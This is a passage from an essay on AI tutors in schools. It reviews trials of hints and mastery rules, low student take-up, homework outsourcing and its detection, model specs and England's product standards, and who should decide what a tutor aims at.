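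Not all of this was laziness, since a student who doesn't understand "undo the multiplication" may reasonably skip to the line that says x − 4 = 6 and study that. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, proposed that the last hint can serve as a worked example, and used response times to tell good use from bad. Roughly, students who stop to think about the answer are studying it, while those who type it in and move on are copying. Their model predicted how much students learned. This supports letting an AI give the answer, provided something makes the student stop and think about it.

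Designers have tried to discourage students from misusing help. Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System* reports that gaming fell by half when software responded to students who gamed their way past material. *Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, found that students used hints more deliberately when they got feedback on how they asked for help. Both results concern behaviour, which is easier to change than test scores.

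Khanmigo's designers removed the last hint, so students can't click through to the answer. But a student who would have done that can now ignore the chat, guess, and read whatever the exercise page shows next. Withholding the answer may have replaced much of the old hint abuse with students not using the chat. Oreopoulos and Low can't test this because they have no comparison with a version that gives answers.

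### Three right answers in a row

In the other Tennessee experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to give students a reason to want help. They ran it in the same county in March 2026, during one mathematics lesson in each of just under 100 teachers' classes. The researchers had built a practice platform called NUMI, which showed every student a short video, set questions and marked the answers immediately. They randomly varied two things from student to student.

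- **The help.** Half the students saw a worked solution after a mistake. The other half had an AI tutor that led them through the mistake in small steps and could also help them start a question.
- **The rule.** Half the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The other half could move on when they liked after trying at least one.

Under the rule, a student who gets 3(x − 4) = 18 wrong can't just glance at the solution and go to the next part. The student has to solve 5(x + 2) = 35 and then another equation, and any mistake sets the count back to zero. Copying x = 10 from the solution doesn't help with the next question, so the quickest way to finish is to learn the method.

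That reasoning depends on students working in a classroom. At home, a student could photograph all three questions with another AI assistant and answer three in a row correctly within a minute. The rule prevents copying from the tutor and the solution page, but not from a second AI.

A student can also get three in a row by luck. A student who gets 40% of questions right, each independently of the others, has about a 31% chance of a run of three somewhere in the first ten questions. A student who gets 60% right needs about nine questions on average to get one. Passing the rule shows that a student probably knows something, but falls well short of showing mastery.

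The results fit that. The rule led students without AI to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, but only 1.2 of those were right. It raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points. On a short test in class a week later, they did no better than students who had been free to move on.

After a mistake, students under the rule who had the AI tutor got the next question right 8.5 percentage points more often than those without it, though they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. On the test a week later, 40.2% of them solved the question that matched the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had only seen solutions, a difference of about 0.06 SD (p = 0.065). The groups did almost equally well on the corresponding question from a topic they hadn't practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something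 specific to the practised topic.

This is the most favourable comparison in the experiment. The analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), made the main outcome the difference between each student's results on practised and unpractised topics. By that measure, combining the tutor with the rule added about 0.04 of a question beyond their separate effects, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The plan is dated 9 April, six days after the test week ended. The researchers may not have looked at the results by then, but a plan written before the lessons would have guarded better against choosing a flattering comparison.

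Still, students used the tutor for only one lesson. Practice of any kind improved results on that type of question by about four percentage points, so three more from the tutor would be a respectable gain if real. Slow pages on some days may also have held the AI group back, because the tutor had to communicate with the platform more often.

Students used NUMI more readily than Khanmigo. Within a single lesson, about 42% of those with both the tutor and the rule typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics, and they averaged more than two guided walkthroughs after mistakes. The tutor opened those conversations itself, at a moment when the student couldn't just move on. It is unclear whether students would keep using it this much over a whole year, since any tutor has some novelty in its first hour.

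This result fits poorly with the view that incentives matter more than the tutor, because neither the rule nor the tutor measurably improved learning on its own.

### Someone has to run the session

All of this assumes that students open the program. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor for young children in high-poverty districts. Children were supposed to use it for at least two half-hour sessions a week. In one district, the sessions were for grades 1 to 5 in an after-school programme, and in the other, for grades 1 to 3 during the school day. The researchers randomly assigned some children a human helper, who checked in with a small group, kept them going and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. In the second district, the helpers were middle-school students with a free period.

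Among the children without a helper, 39% in the first district and 47% in the second never used the tutor over 14 to 31 weeks. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, while the provider recommends thirty.

When a six-year-old never logs in during months of scheduled sessions, it seems more likely that many sessions never took place, or that nobody noticed what the child was doing, than that the child refused every time. The children who used the tutor tended to be better readers already and were less likely to have special educational needs.

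Children with helpers used the tutor more, even though talk with the helpers took up about half of each session. They spent one more minute a week on the tutor in the first district and 4.4 more in the second, and read 71% and 80% more stories. Their reading scores did not improve, but the extra time over the whole trial came to only about 22 and 98 minutes per child, which is too little to expect an improvement. Robinson said, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

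LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* quotes Susanna Loeb, another of the researchers, as saying that very low take-up is the biggest finding in research on AI tutors generally. The makers of Amira, an AI reading tutor that some states have bought, reply that such tutors work when schools implement them well. That may well be true, but implementing them well is most of the difficulty.

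Deer Valley, a school district in Arizona, did better at getting students to take part. In 2025–26 it gave about 6,000 middle-school students a mathematics tutor called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped by text, by voice or on a shared whiteboard, through a cartoon version of the teacher. Barshay reports that half the students solved at least two problems a week, whereas only about 5% of students use most educational software as recommended. But two problems a week is a modest amount, and only 6% of the Deer Valley students spent half an hour a week on Goblins.

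The students who reached two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this to three months of learning. But the study did not randomly assign students to solve more problems. Students who do the work their teacher sets are likely to be more diligent in other ways, and a diligent student's marks would have risen without Goblins. Goblins points out that the study compared users with similar classmates who had the same teachers, which helps account for differences between teachers but not differences in diligence.

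The gain also seems suspiciously large. The minimum of two problems a week comes to about fifty over the year, or perhaps four hours' work at five minutes each. At the best rate the Khan Academy classrooms achieved, four hours would produce a gain of about 0.04 SD. Many of the users must have done more than the minimum, and Goblins may teach faster than Khan Academy, but a good part of the 0.11 SD gain probably comes from differences between the students who used Goblins and those who didn't. Accelerate hopes to run a randomised trial.

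The Arizona study does show that students will use an AI tutor when a teacher assigns work on it. Voice may also have helped, and so may the tutor's ability to use Spanish, since some of the students it reached were English learners.

### Putting practice where an adult can see it

Making Khan Academy part of a compulsory session in Hamilton County got students to practice for about half an hour a week, while the median student with voluntary access does almost no practice. The sessions were scheduled for more than two hours a week, but students lost most of that time to assemblies, tests, absences and other disruptions. A school that moves homework into the school day can expect to lose a good share of the hours in the same way.

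The programme cost about $15 per student per year, because the county was already paying staff to run the sessions. Intensive human tutoring produces larger gains, between 0.2 and 0.4 SD a year, but costs several thousand dollars per student. A school without spare sessions would pay something in between. For example, a school of 900 students that wants an hour of supervised practice four days a week, in rooms of 30, would need 120 hours of supervision a week, or six more teachers at 20 hours each.

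The supervisors need not be teachers. Robinson's helpers in the second district were about thirteen years old, and they raised use. If the tutor answers most of the questions, an adult who keeps phones away and notices who has stopped working could cost much less than a mathematics teacher. The work would be dull, though, and schools already struggle to fill jobs like that.

### Homework marks and exams

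Reducing the weight of homework needs no supervision. In the example from earlier, homework counted for 30% of the final mark, and a student who would average 70 could gain 9 points by handing in the AI's work. Students who have AI do their practice seem to lose around 15% to 20% of their exam marks, which for this student is 10 to 14 marks out of 100, or 7 to 10 points of the final mark. Copying therefore roughly breaks even and saves the student a lot of time. If homework counts for 10%, copying gains only 3 points and loses 9 to 13, so a student who does the work finishes 6 to 10 points ahead of one who copies.

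Students seem unlikely to respond to that arithmetic. They would have to know about the loss, and the Turkish students who had relied on an open assistant didn't notice theirs. Most AI users in the Chinese county seem to have outsourced their homework even though its marks didn't count towards college. Giving homework less weight removes one reason to copy it, but copying would still free students' evenings, which may be the stronger reason. The lower weight also gives students who were doing the homework for the marks a reason to stop.

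One way round this is to begin the lesson with a short quiz and mark that instead of the homework. The quiz can be two questions from last night's sheet with the numbers changed, done on paper without devices. A student who did the work should find them easy. At two minutes a paper, a teacher with five classes of 30 would spend five hours marking each round. Students can mark each other's papers, which cuts the time to a few minutes but makes the marks less reliable.

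Banning AI from coursework without changing anything else looks less promising. Christian Rojas compared two course sections at UMass Amherst, one with AI and one without, and found no difference in exam results. The sections had only 29 and 28 students, so the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 0.75 SD. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a ban will raise exam marks.

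Several institutions, including Berkeley's law school and the University of Sydney, have moved towards supervised assessment. Their policies aren't evidence that students learn more, but supervision does make marks a useful measure of what students know again. If a college relied on ALEKS placement tests taken at home, where AI can answer the word problems, it would put some students in courses they weren't ready for.

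Monthly exams didn't stop students in the Chinese county from outsourcing their homework, perhaps because each exam came after several weeks of copying. More frequent tests should work better, because each would come soon enough after the homework for students to connect the two.

Oral exams are the hardest to outsource, but they take the most teacher time. At 25 hours for each round of 150 students, three rounds a year take a teacher about two working weeks. A quicker option is to pick three students out of 30 at random at the start of each lesson and ask each about their homework for two minutes. This takes six minutes, and each student gets a turn about once in ten lessons on average. It is easy to spot a student who can't explain the second line of their own solution, but teachers need to ask tactfully, since a shy student may also go blank.

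AI could take over some of the marking. In *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, Hall recounts that Cameron Blevins, a historian at the University of Colorado Denver, ran three student essays from 2019 through an AI grader in 2024 and found that it mostly agreed with him. Three essays are too few to prove much, but marking is the part of testing where AI is most likely to save time. It is less likely to save supervision or lesson time, and a weekly 20-minute test takes a tenth of the teaching time in a subject with 200 minutes a week.

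More exams also mean more pressure, but schools can separate tests that help students learn from tests that certify what they can do, which they tend to combine. Roediger and Karpicke found the benefit of recall practice in a laboratory, where no grade depended on it, so frequent low-stakes quizzes should bring most of that benefit. Only the certifying tests need stakes, and those can stay rare.

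### Homework that takes too little time

Online homework can show teachers how long a student took, which paper homework can't. In the Chinese records that Strömberg and colleagues used, a high mark on an assignment finished unusually fast was the best sign that an AI had done the work.

A teacher can look for the same pattern, but some students who finish quickly will have done their own work. Suppose that in a class of 30, ten students outsource their homework and eight of them finish suspiciously fast, while one of the other twenty is simply quick. Then one of the nine suspects is innocent. If only two students outsource and both finish fast, the same quick student is one of three suspects. Several weeks of short times are better evidence than one, and a student whose times suddenly drop by half is more suspicious than one who was always quick.

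Short homework times also don't reveal every kind of AI use. NUMI's tutor made students slower, so a class that uses a guided tutor should take longer than usual, and a threshold based on last year's times would miss students who had switched to an open assistant. Times are also easy to disguise. The Chinese students had little reason to do so, but a student who knows that the teacher is checking can open the worksheet and wait an hour before handing in the AI's answers.

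For that reason, it is better to respond to a short time by talking with the student than by punishing them. The teacher can write 4(2x − 1) = 28 on the board and ask the student to solve it, which takes a minute and gives much better evidence than the short time does.

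## Who controls a tutor's behaviour today

A fourteen-year-old at a school in England types "solve 3(x − 4) = 18" into a chatbot one evening. The company that trained the model, the company that built the app, the school, the teacher and the student's parents can each make the chatbot more or less likely to reply with only "x = 10", but the student can get round nearly all of them. The teacher can find out what the student learned by asking them to solve an equation on the board, but only after the chatbot has replied to the homework.

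### What the developer decides

The model's developer has the most control, because training determines how the model replies when nobody has given it other instructions, which for an equation usually means a full solution. Schools and app makers can usually only add instructions or block the product. (The exception is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, as Alibaba does with many Qwen models. Anyone with the skill and the computers can then train it further.)

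Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of how they want their models to behave, and parts of each apply to a student who would learn more by working alone. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith write that people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". If someone asks for code and doesn't want a lesson in how to write it, Claude should just write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

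A student who writes "I have a test on Friday and I want to understand these" has therefore given Claude a reason to hold back the answers. If a student types only the equation, Claude has almost no evidence of what they want, and the rest of the document favours answering. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which fits an undergraduate better than a fourteen-year-old, and they count unwanted lecturing as a fault. If Claude gives less help than someone asked for, they want it to make that clear rather than present a hint as the best it can do.

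OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines agency by substituting its own judgment. OpenAI gives the example of a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT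 could tell a student that solving the next equation alone would help later, but it should still give the answer, not just a hint, if the student wants it.

The Spec also sorts its principles by who can override them. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override principles at "user level", and that context alone can override the weaker ones, which OpenAI calls guidelines. OpenAI describes its new material on agency as defaults, so a student can presumably switch it off by asking for just the answer.

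Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, advises readers to check in practice how closely the models follow the spec. Even if the models followed the documents perfectly, neither chatbot would become a guided tutor for a student who just asks for a solution.

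A company that builds a product on one of these models can change how the model behaves. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build applications direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. A tutoring company can therefore instruct GPT to give hints, and a student's demand for the answer shouldn't cancel that instruction. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect the reasonable product decisions of "operators", the companies that build on Claude, without requiring a justification. How well a tutor holds back answers depends on how good its instructions are, as the three chemistry tutors showed.

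### A mode the student can switch off

The guided modes inside general chatbots work through instructions too. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Study Mode in July 2025 as a set of written instructions that the ordinary model follows while the mode is on, and students can turn it on and off from a menu. Students also have to choose Claude's Learning Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock Study Mode on at launch.

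Turning off Study Mode gives a student more power than arguing with a tutor does. It removes the tutoring instructions, so the model answers as it normally would. A student who argues with a tutoring company's product is asking the model to disobey the company, and the model should decline.

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the height of the school year. That is about six for each of the roughly 75 million school and college students in the United States. Activity rises on Sunday evenings, when no teacher is in the room. OpenAI also counted as many as 70 million conversations a week in which users of all ages were testing themselves, so many people also use the general chatbot to practise.

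### What schools, teachers and parents can set

A school decides which products it buys, which pupils have accounts, and what pupils can open on its devices and network. It can insist that a supplier turn a feature off, as New York City did with the AI in some of its software. Administrators may also be able to set how a product made for schools replies, so that pupils cannot switch it from giving hints to giving answers. But these controls apply only to the school's accounts and equipment, not to a pupil's personal account on a personal phone.

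Teachers have more control over the task than over the tool. A teacher can have students solve equations on paper in class, or assign them inside a guided tutor, as the teachers in Deer Valley did with Goblins. Some products also let the teacher choose whether the tutor guides students or gives them answers, though teachers may leave the setting unchanged, as most of the Maryland professors did. A teacher can forbid AI on a take-home worksheet, but the student decides whether to obey.

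Parents mostly control whether and when a child uses a chatbot, and have much less say over how it helps. Under the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, a parent who had linked accounts with a teenager could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off features such as voice, memory and image generation. The controls did not include a choice between hints and answers. The teenager could also unlink the account, though the parent would be notified. Parents who manage a young child's Google account can turn Gemini off. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* includes respect for families' different relationships with technology among its principles. But an on-off switch is little help to a parent who wants a tutor that makes the child do the algebra.

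### England's product safety standards

England's government has gone much further into the details of a reply than Norway's or New York City's has. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) is a set of standards for AI products in schools and colleges. In January 2026 the department added standards on pupils' cognitive and emotional development, on mental health and on manipulation. The purpose of the first of these is to prevent "cognitive deskilling", the loss of abilities that pupils no longer exercise. The Department for Education expects products for learners to:

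- give no final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default;
- start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually;
- ask the learner for something first, such as a first step or an account of what they understand so far;
- show a full solution only after a genuine attempt;
- put some obstacle, or a teacher's approval, in the way of switching from a coaching mode to one that gives solutions more freely;
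- track and report when learners hand their thinking over to the system, which the department calls cognitive offloading.

A product that followed these standards would ask the fourteen-year-old for the first step in solving 3(x − 4) = 18. ChatGPT's Study Mode would not meet them, even with perfect hints, because a pupil can leave it with a click.

The department doesn't define a genuine attempt, and suppliers will find it hard to define one themselves. If any entry counts, a pupil can type x = 5 and get the solution. If the software judges the attempt, it will sometimes turn away a pupil who is completely lost and can only guess. A wrong answer with a recognisable cause, such as 7⅓, is good evidence that the pupil tried, but the pupils who most need a full solution are the least likely to give that kind of answer.

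The department has also taken a side in the argument about beginners. It allows exceptions "in specific cases", and its one example is the review of prior knowledge. A defender of worked examples would instead make the exception for pupils who have never seen the method. A supplier could argue that a first lesson is a specific case too, but a cautious supplier will probably give hints to everyone.

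The department treats essays more loosely than equations. It names three kinds of product that the standards on cognitive development cover: personalised learning tools, digital assistants such as chatbots, and tools that encourage participation. The department says the list isn't complete, but it omits research and writing aids, which are on the equivalent list for emotional development. The department also accepts that writing aids may offer full solutions more readily. A pupil with an essay due on *Macbeth* could therefore get more done for them than a pupil with a page of algebra, once past whatever obstacle the supplier has put in the way.

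Under other standards, suppliers should avoid persistent questioning unless it has a clear teaching purpose. Following this standard might have spared some pupils their exasperation with LearnLM. Suppliers should also build in time limits that pupils can't bypass. When a pupil reaches the limit, the session ends and stays closed until a teacher or administrator resets it.

Teachers would receive regular reports on how often pupils ask the product to do the work, how much of it the product does, and how long each pupil spends using it. The department gives examples of what to count:

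- clicking a button that reveals a solution;
- pasting text into an answer box;
- accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in more than a few words;
- choosing an option such as "complete this for me".

Clicks to see the solution are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a pupil who studies the solution clicks the same button as one who copies it. Response times would help to tell the two apart, as they did for Shih and colleagues, but the department doesn't ask for that data.

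### What force the standards have

The standards are guidance, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department writes that products "should" meet them and that it "expects" certain behaviour. Under headings such as privacy and security, it lists laws that the standards could help a supplier or school comply with, but it lists none under cognitive development. A supplier whose tutor gives the answer straight away is ignoring official advice, but the department names no law that the supplier is breaking.

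Suppliers still have a commercial reason to comply, because English schools can use the standards to decide what to buy. The department also makes suppliers responsible for behaviour that depends on someone else's model. A small company that builds a tutor on GPT has to make sure the tutor holds answers back, although the company can't retrain GPT and may only be able to use instructions and filters.

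The standards cover products that companies deploy, market or make accessible for use in education. ChatGPT accounts that a school gave its pupils would presumably count, and the school would have reason to ask for a locked version. The standards don't cover an account that a pupil opens at home, or schools in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 covers many general chatbots. According to the Department for Education, it applies to AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. These services must assess their risks, deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. They must also use highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Correct homework answers are not harmful content, so a chatbot that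 does all of a child's homework can still comply with the Act.

### Rules in other countries

Norway and New York City restrict whether younger pupils use AI at school, but neither sets out how an AI tutor should reply once pupils are allowed one. In May 2025, China's education authorities published guidelines that barred primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, while letting teachers use it in class where appropriate. The guidelines gave older pupils more freedom, as Norway later did. The secondary pupils in the county Strömberg and colleagues studied were too old for the ban, and the study's records end a month after the guidelines were published, so they can't show whether such a rule changes what children do at home.

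All of these rules work through schools, but some American states have passed laws that bind the companies behind chatbots, and these apply even on a child's own phone. Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* describes Washington's HB 2225 as one of a growing number of laws that turn concerns about minors and AI companionship into product requirements, and also mentions New York and California. These laws were written to protect children who form attachments to chatbots, and they don't cover tutoring. A legislature that can require a company to change how its chatbot talks to a lonely teenager could probably also require the chatbot to give algebra hints instead of answers.

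European law has a similar gap. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* cites the EU's data protection regulation, AI Act and Digital Services Act, along with Britain's Online Safety Act, as the framework for chatbots that young people use. The AI Act has specific rules for education, but the strictest apply to systems that do things such as deciding admissions or marking students' work, which a chatbot that solves a homework problem does not do.

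Governments have regulated school tutors to protect children's learning, but hardly any rule about learning applies to general chatbots, which they have regulated for children's safety. China provides a partial exception. During the national college entrance exam in June 2025, several companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, disabled the functions that let their chatbots answer questions from photographs. The measure was meant to prevent cheating and lasted only for exam hours, but it shows that companies can withhold answers across a whole country at once. It also affected adults who were not sitting the exam. A permanent rule for school pupils alone would require a way to tell children from adults, so the age checks in the Online Safety Act could matter for homework even though Parliament intended them to address other dangers.

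A fourteen-year-old in England may therefore have two tutors. The one in the school's software prompts the pupil for a first step and reports to the teacher if the pupil keeps asking for solutions. The department expects the school account's filters against harmful content to work on any device, including a pupil's smartphone, and a supplier could make the hints follow the account in the same way. But the pupil can open ChatGPT on the same phone under a personal account and get the full solution in seconds. The school's software should record the answer as offloading if the pupil pastes it in, but if the pupil types it, the teacher's report will show a correct answer and no request for help.

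## Who should decide what a tutor aims at

The school's tutor is meant to get a fourteen-year-old to work out the equation, while the personal chatbot on the pupil's phone is meant to satisfy whoever is typing. A trial can show which of them produces better marks next month, but not whether those marks matter more than a free evening. Somebody has to choose, even if only by leaving a default unchanged. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made such a choice when they set λ, their penalty for giving away a solution.

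Schools could want things other than marks. A tutor that aimed at marks would drill the pupil on whatever the exam usually asks. One that aimed at curiosity might spend half an hour on why some equations have no solution, and one that aimed at independence would gradually stop answering. Students, parents, teachers, developers and governments all have some claim to decide what a tutor aims at.

### What students know and what they misjudge

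Only the student knows why they are asking, and an adult may prefer convenience. Someone learning Spanish for a holiday can give up and let a phone translate everything, and others have little right to object.

The usual objection to letting students decide is that they misjudge what teaches them, as Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders did. In a 2019 study of Harvard physics classes by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, students learned more from active lessons than from lectures but felt they had learned less. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high achievers who used the AI in the Turkish trial of GPT-4 were too optimistic about their learning. Teachers made the opposite mistake and tended to dismiss the AI's advantages, so if they decided instead, their choices would be biased too.

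Students may also dislike help that makes them think. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, studied adults on an online master's course who could ask an AI for hints about errors in their code. In one trial, some students saw an optional question about their own work before each hint. They rated 54% of the hints helpful, compared with 61% among students who saw no question, but the two groups gave only about 90 ratings in total, so the gap could easily be chance.

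In another trial, the researchers invited every student to reflect before each hint, and students could again leave the answer blank. The researchers asked some students only what the bug might be, and the others also what it did to the program and how they might fix it. The students with the longer prompt proposed fixes more often and rated fewer hints helpful. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test treated all 381 ratings as independent when they came from at most 64 students, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Neither group was more likely to solve the problem on the next try. Students may prefer the less demanding tutor, but the trial doesn't show that the demanding one taught them more.

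All these mistakes are about methods. A student who wants to pass an exam and thinks reading solutions will be enough is wrong about how to pass, so a tutor that holds back a solution may be serving the student's own goal. A student who doesn't care about the exam isn't making that mistake. Evidence that students misjudge their learning is therefore a good reason to tell them so and to choose a careful default, but a weaker reason to overrule someone who understands the consequences and accepts them.

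Many students also want limits. Davies's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* reports that pupils in an English consultation had asked for a "schools mode" before the government told suppliers to withhold full solutions by default. The pupils also wanted the government to show that tools were safe and accurate before schools used them, and they wanted pupils to have a say in approving them.

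Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, interviewed 16 German students aged 12 to 18 about imagined lessons with AI. Most wanted some choice over their work, but several doubted that they or their classmates would choose well. A 12-year-old could see "a lot of students just picking the easier way" to get more free time.

A student who chooses a strict tutor in September and demands the answer in November has expressed two preferences, and it isn't obvious that the later one should take priority. A tutor could respect both by letting students turn off its limits on giving answers after a day's delay. The delay would keep students from turning the limits off just because they were tired that night, and it would be only a small inconvenience to those who had really changed their minds.

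### Parents and the child's future

Parents remain responsible for a child long after a teacher has moved on to another class. They know whether homework regularly leaves the child in tears, and they may have reasons for caring about a subject. In *Parents, Government, and Children*, the political theorist William Galston argues that it is right, within limits, for parents' convictions to shape what their children learn.

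Parents differ in time, knowledge and aims. One parent can explain why 3(x − 4) isn't 3x − 4, while another works all evening or never learned algebra. If a tutor's settings depend on parents, children whose parents never find the settings will get the company's defaults. Some parents who do find them will want full marks on the next day's homework.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that parents hold some of a child's choices only in trust. A small child can't yet exercise an adult's right to choose a religion or a job, but other people can violate that right in advance by removing the choice before the child grows up. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby, who can't walk down the street. Someone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the baby's right to do so. Feinberg called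 these rights together the child's right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), in *Philosophy of Education*, explains that he saw the protecting adult as a trustee who guards the child's rights partly against the child.

Feinberg developed the idea by discussing *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court sided with Old Order Amish parents who refused to keep their children in school until the age the state required. The parents thought secular education threatened their religious and farming life. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, a legal article that applies Feinberg's idea to medicine, he thought the parents were severely limiting their children's careers. He preferred Justice White's separate opinion, which recognised the state's interest in developing children's talents and preparing them for the life they might later choose.

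By the same reasoning, a fifteen-year-old who has AI do all their algebra may be giving up engineering without ever deciding to. That would justify adults in overriding the child's objections, and equally in overriding a parent who was happy with the arrangement. But Feinberg's argument is about habits, since copying a single worksheet doesn't limit a child's future options, and a tutor usually can't tell from one request whether it is part of a habit.

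Millum argues that a child's right to an open future gives little guidance about what adults should do. An adult may choose among thousands of ways of life, and a child whose future had to stay as open as possible would need the skills for all of them. No child has the time, since an hour spent on algebra can't be spent on the violin. Most writers therefore ask only for a reasonable range of skills and options. They then need some other way to decide which skills belong in that range, and Feinberg doesn't provide one.

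Millum also thinks the argument from adult rights is invalid, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and a small child can't yet make autonomous decisions. In another article, *No right to an open future*, he says that the good claims people make in the name of this right are based on the child's interests or on other, undisputed rights.

Galston also doubts the right. But even if both are correct, few people would deny that leaving school unable to read or calculate is against a child's interests. That supports a minimum set of aims that parents can add to but can't switch off. Algebra is a harder case, because many careers require it but many adults never use it.

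### Teachers, and what happened when they got an assistant

A teacher knows that the class started brackets on Tuesday and that one pupil says "I don't get it" before reading the question. Both facts affect whether the tutor's next reply should be a hint or a worked example. Some of the better results came from university courses in which instructors built their own tutors.

Teachers can misuse AI for the same reasons students do. In the trial reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools an AI teaching assistant, while the others taught as usual. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the trial covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o. Over ten weeks in spring 2025, the teachers who had the assistant mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

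Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average achievement didn't change. But where a teacher's students had got low marks before the trial, their confidence and their scores on externally run exams fell.

The researchers treat those earlier marks as a sign of weaker teaching, though the marks could also reflect weaker students. The researchers didn't watch lessons or read the materials, so they can't say what went wrong. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers rewrote the AI's drafts and weaker ones used them unchanged, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI, so the trial measures the effect of this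 assistant, not of AI in general.

Sungu and his colleagues call the result a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person acts for another and can save effort at the other's expense. Here, the teacher saves time by giving students a duller lesson. This is a reason to be cautious about letting teachers set a tutor's objective unchecked, but the evidence is indirect because writing worksheets with AI is different from deciding how much a tutor should help.

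Students may trust teachers with that decision more than teachers expect. Nagashima and colleagues also interviewed 15 teachers, using versions of the same storyboards drawn from the teacher's side, and compared their views with the students'. Several teachers thought students would accept a computer's decisions more readily than theirs, because students suspect teachers of ulterior motives, such as separating troublemakers. The students mostly said they trusted their teachers more. They doubted that an AI could tell who gets on with whom or when someone is having a bad day.

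Students and teachers both wanted a teacher to be able to correct the AI when it set the wrong task. They disagreed more about records. Students would show their work to their own teacher but wanted to control who else saw it. Teachers expected struggling students to opt out if they could, which would hide the students who needed help. One teacher asked, "To what extent is teaching and learning a democratic process?" Another thought students might feel less pressure if they weren't told that the system was alerting the teacher.

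The study had too few participants to show how common any of these views are. The students and teachers didn't know each other, and few people in German schools had used such systems, so they were mostly reacting to an idea. But the disagreement about records is likely to recur wherever a tutor tells teachers when students ask for answers, because a student may see this as surveillance while a teacher sees it as a request for help.

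### Developers and the opinions already in the model

Only the developer can set a tutor's defaults for everyone, including students whose parents are at work and whose teachers have never opened the settings. Developers can also test a change on millions of conversations, which no school can do. If they choose the defaults well, students benefit greatly.

AI companies also earn money when students keep using their products, and a student who can't get an answer from one chatbot can get it from another. A company that withholds answers when its competitors don't therefore risks losing users and revenue, even if its staff would like to withhold them. Training models on users' preferences also pushes the models toward giving answers, as Choi and colleagues point out. Schools can refuse to buy a product, but they can't remove the people who decide how a free chatbot responds to their students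 at home.

Developers can't avoid this decision by staying neutral, because a model has to reply in some way. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) measured the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A panel of 23 education experts rated 48 principles, and Autenrieth turned each into three short scenarios: one that followed the principle, one neutral and one that went against it. The model then chose between every possible pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, for a total of 102,960 choices.

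The model's choices were very consistent. Only 22 of 10,000 sets of three scenarios formed a loop in which it chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Where the experts agreed with one another, the model mostly agreed with them. In the scenario it ranked fifth-highest, an AI showed a learner some examples and asked what pattern they could see.

GPT-5.1 took a side on a question that divided the experts. In the final round, 17 experts considered whether an AI should give emotional support. Eight wanted it to notice stress and refer the student to a person, eight thought both this and direct support had their place, and one preferred direct support. GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotions more often than those on any other theme. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because each theme's average includes scenarios that went against the theme's principles, so a theme with mild bad examples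 would score well. The test was also in German and covered only one model.

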